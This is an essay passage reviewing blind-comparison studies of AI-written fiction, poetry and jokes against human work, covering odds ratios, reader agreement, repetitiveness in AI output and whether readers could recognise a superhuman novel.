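Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon ran a larger test for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). They asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate fifty acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and the Nobel laureate Han Kang. For each passage of up to 450 words, a writer received twenty samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and an outline of what should happen. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini received the same instructions.

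The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on the complete works of each of thirty living authors, leaving out the passages the writers had to imitate. Readers compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 other people with college degrees.

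Revista Bula's *ChatGPT aprendeu a imitar Haruki Murakami, Salman Rushdie e Kazuo Ishiguro* gives ChatGPT's estimated share of wins:

| Readers | Question | Before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Which is better written? | 19.3% | 57.8% |
| Writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 32.0% | 74.1% |
| Other graduates | Which is better written? | 62.1% | 69.9% |
| Other graduates | Which is closer to the author's style? | 52.5% | 80.3% |

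The extra training reversed the writers' verdict, perhaps partly because it removed habits that had annoyed them, such as clichés and over-explained emotions. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the passages from ordinary prompting but only 3% of those from the specially trained models.

The paper reports odds ratios, which make the preferences sound stronger than they were. On quality, the writers' preference for the trained models had an odds ratio of 1.87, which corresponds to a win rate of 58% (95% range roughly 52% to 63%). The ratio doesn't mean almost two wins for every loss, because it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage (0.58/0.42) by the odds of choosing the human one (0.42/0.58).

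The writers also largely agreed with each other. The paper's agreement figures imply that two writers would pick the same passage as better written in roughly 84% of pairs, compared with 51% by chance. The narrow overall lead therefore seems to come from the AI passage being clearly better in some pairs and the human one being clearly better in slightly fewer, rather than from the passages being hard to tell apart. The other graduates agreed in only about 63% of pairs, compared with 58% by chance. They tended to prefer the AI's passages but agreed little about which of them were good.

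A 58% win rate isn't "reliably better", and there are other reasons not to call these models superhuman. The human passages came from talented writers near the start of their careers, not from Atwood or Rushdie, whose passages readers saw only as a guide to style. The trained models learned from complete works, while the writers received twenty samples. The researchers set no deadline, but one writer told interviewers she had worked under time pressure and treated the task as a paid job. Each trained model contributed only one passage, so the writers' verdict is based on thirty pieces of AI writing.

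Imitation is also a narrower skill than writing well. When ChatGPT imitated Kazuo Ishiguro, both groups of readers combined chose its passage 94% of the time for style but only 49% of the time for quality. A 450-word passage also can't test whether a model can sustain a plot over hundreds of pages, as a novel requires. Still, trained writers in the study slightly preferred short literary passages by a model several generations old to their colleagues' work. They might prefer passages by newer models by a wider margin.

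### What general readers prefer

Studies with larger audiences tend to favour AI. In a blind New York Times quiz mentioned by Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers compared passages, and 54% preferred the AI-generated text. With so many readers, random variation in who took part doesn't explain the lead, but the lead is small and could change with different passages.

A Villanova University study published in August 2026 had 2,587 adults read complete stories from a set of six, according to 24tv's *Не такі вже й помиї* (2026). Professional authors had written three of them for prestigious literary magazines, and the other three were ChatGPT's versions of the same stories. Readers rated ChatGPT's versions as better and more absorbing. Some readers were told, not always truthfully, who had written a story, and AI stories labelled as human got the highest ratings. According to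 Mehrotra's *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (2026), readers preferred the AI stories only until they learned who had written them.

Thousands of readers make the average rating of each story precise, but they can't make up for having only three human stories. ChatGPT was also rewriting plots that people had invented, so the study provides little evidence about whether it could invent a good one. The researchers think readers liked its versions because they were more direct and had clearer themes, while the originals took more effort to interpret.

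If winning a blind vote among general readers were enough to make an AI a superhuman poet, a chatbot model from 2022 would already qualify. In a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery mixed poems by Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and other famous poets with imitations by that model, an early version of ChatGPT. Their readers, most of whom had little experience of poetry, identified the authorship correctly only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, and on average rated the imitations higher.

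Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, accepts that non-experts modestly prefer AI writing in such tests but questions what this preference means. He had earlier responded to a similar quiz about pictures with an essay called "People prefer A.I. art because people prefer bad art". That explanation is too hasty, because a reader who wants a clear story at the end of a long day isn't making a mistake. But she is judging the text for that purpose, and she might judge it differently after a second reading or a seminar. The votes are good evidence that AI can please many readers with a short text, but this is a weaker claim than saying it writes better than Dickinson.

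### Jokes

Jokes are harder to judge than they may seem, because people laugh at different things. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes about news headlines without knowing where the jokes came from. All three agreed on only 31.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random.

The best-known data on humour comes from the New Yorker's weekly contest, in which readers submit captions for a cartoon. In 2024, Jifan Zhang and colleagues used more than 250 million ratings from the contest to study AI humour, and found that captions by leading models, including GPT-4, were less funny than those by the top human contestants. Individual disagreements average out over so many ratings, so researchers could in principle use the contest to identify AI captions that a broad audience finds funnier than any by a human.

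A smaller study from the same year was more favorable to AI. Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz compared headlines from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, with headlines ChatGPT had written in the same style, and readers found them about equally funny. Matching professional writers is a respectable result, but ChatGPT had examples of their work to imitate and only had to write very short jokes.

More recent research mostly compares AI models with each other or tests something easier than being funny. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) uses New Yorker captions to test whether models can explain a joke, which critics can often do without being able to write one. *HumorRank* (2026) ranks nine models using two other models as judges. On each set of jokes, the judges disagreed about the order of only two of the 36 pairs of models.

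Even when AI judges agree that a joke is funny, people may disagree. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) looked at oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. AI judges' ratings of human answers correlated only weakly with people's ratings, and the AI judges sometimes gave high scores to answers that had nothing to do with the prompt. Training a model to score well with such judges might therefore produce jokes that people don't find funny.

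There seems to be no recent contest between leading models and professional comedians with a human audience. At best, the evidence on humour so far supports a tie between AI and professionals on very short jokes. That evidence doesn't cover most of a comedian's work, such as building a twenty-minute set in which later jokes depend on earlier ones.

### The tenth story by the same model

All these tests compare one text with another. A model can win every comparison and its texts can still be worse to read as a collection than those of human writers, because the model's texts may resemble each other.

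In 2023, Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and more than 90% of its answers were variations on the same 25 jokes. Any one of them might have done well in a blind comparison, but an audience would tire of a comedian who kept repeating them. Later models may have a larger repertoire, but a test in which each judge sees only one joke wouldn't reveal whether they do.

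The same can happen when people write with AI. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) let some writers of very short stories get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated these stories higher on average than stories by people who worked alone, and the less creative writers gained the most. Each writer therefore had an incentive to use the tool, but the stories written with AI were also more similar to each other.

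A simple example shows how much repetition can matter. Suppose human stories are all different, and a reader gets 8 points of enjoyment from each. The first AI story is worth 10 points, but AI stories are all alike, so the value halves with each later one, to 5 points for the second and 2.5 for the third.

| Stories read | Total from human stories | Total from AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
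| 2 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 40 | 19.4 |

The AI wins the blind test of single stories, but a reader who wants several is better off with the human writers. Researchers could detect this difference by asking judges to compare whole collections. They would also have to decide whether to compare the AI's variety with that of one author or many, because a single novelist repeats herself too. One author is a fair comparison for someone choosing a holiday book. If millions of people get their stories from the same model, the better comparison is with everything human authors publish.

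AI writing doesn't have to be uniform. Developers can make a model choose less predictable words, and Chakrabarty and colleagues trained thirty models that each learned a different author's style. But training on majority preferences tends to make writing more uniform, because if people even slightly prefer happy endings, a model could learn to write one every time.

### Could anyone recognise a superhuman novel?

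Some people think it makes no sense to imagine an AI writing a novel as far above Tolstoy as the best chess engine is above Magnus Carlsen, because a novel's value lies in what it does for readers. For example, no reader would notice a pun that worked in forty languages at once, so it wouldn't make the novel any better.

Science 2.0's *AI and the End of Human Exceptionalism* raises the possibility that an AI-written novel might one day strike us as "godlike", the word the Go champion Ke Jie used for AlphaGo's moves. But Ke Jie knew AlphaGo had won, so he had reason to credit moves he didn't understand. A reader baffled by a novel has no such result to show whether it is profound or just confusing.

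The reply is that readers constantly recognise work they could never have produced. Most people who admire *Middlemarch* couldn't write a page of it. If V(t) is the value of a text t to human readers, then

max of V(t) over all possible texts ≥ max of V(t) over texts that people have written

It is hard to believe that a human author has already written the best possible book, when people have written so few of the possible ones. The limit on literature is therefore what readers can appreciate, and that may be well above what writers have achieved. This rebuts the claim that superhuman literature is impossible, but it doesn't show how much better than human literature it could be. A future novel might be as far above *Middlemarch* as *Middlemarch* is above a decent thriller, or it might be only a little better, and readers' verdicts would only roughly distinguish these cases.

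For some people, part of a book's value comes from who wrote it. They read a memoir of grief partly because someone lived through it, and the same words from a machine would mean less to them. The effect of labels in the Villanova study fits this view, although it could also reflect prejudice against AI. If authorship matters in this way, blind tests leave out something readers care about, which AI could not provide by writing better.

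The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different difficulty in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024), arguing that great artists change the standard by which we judge them. Deep Blue's victory was easy to recognise because the rules of chess stayed the same, whereas literary standards change. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly after it came out in 1851, and critics didn't treat it as a masterpiece until the 1920s. A reward model trained on the tastes of 1851 would have steered Melville towards another seafaring adventure like the ones that had made him popular. A system that maximises today's approval may likewise become extremely good at writing what readers already like, but never write a book that changes their tastes.

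But Melville had been dead for about thirty years when his reputation recovered, so he couldn't argue for the book. The text and a new generation of readers changed the standard. If an AI wrote an equally strange book and readers gradually learned to love it, they would have the same evidence of greatness that they have for *Moby-Dick*. Aaronson's argument doesn't rule out an AI writing such a book, whether by accident or because its developers reward unusual writing.

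His argument is a stronger objection to training a system to do this reliably. AlphaZero got the result of each practice game as soon as it ended, but *Moby-Dick* was not widely recognized as a great novel until some seventy years after it was published. Tastes in jokes and songs change faster, so a system might learn to anticipate or even lead them. A blind comparison of two novels can show which one readers prefer now, but not which one later generations will use to judge other novels.
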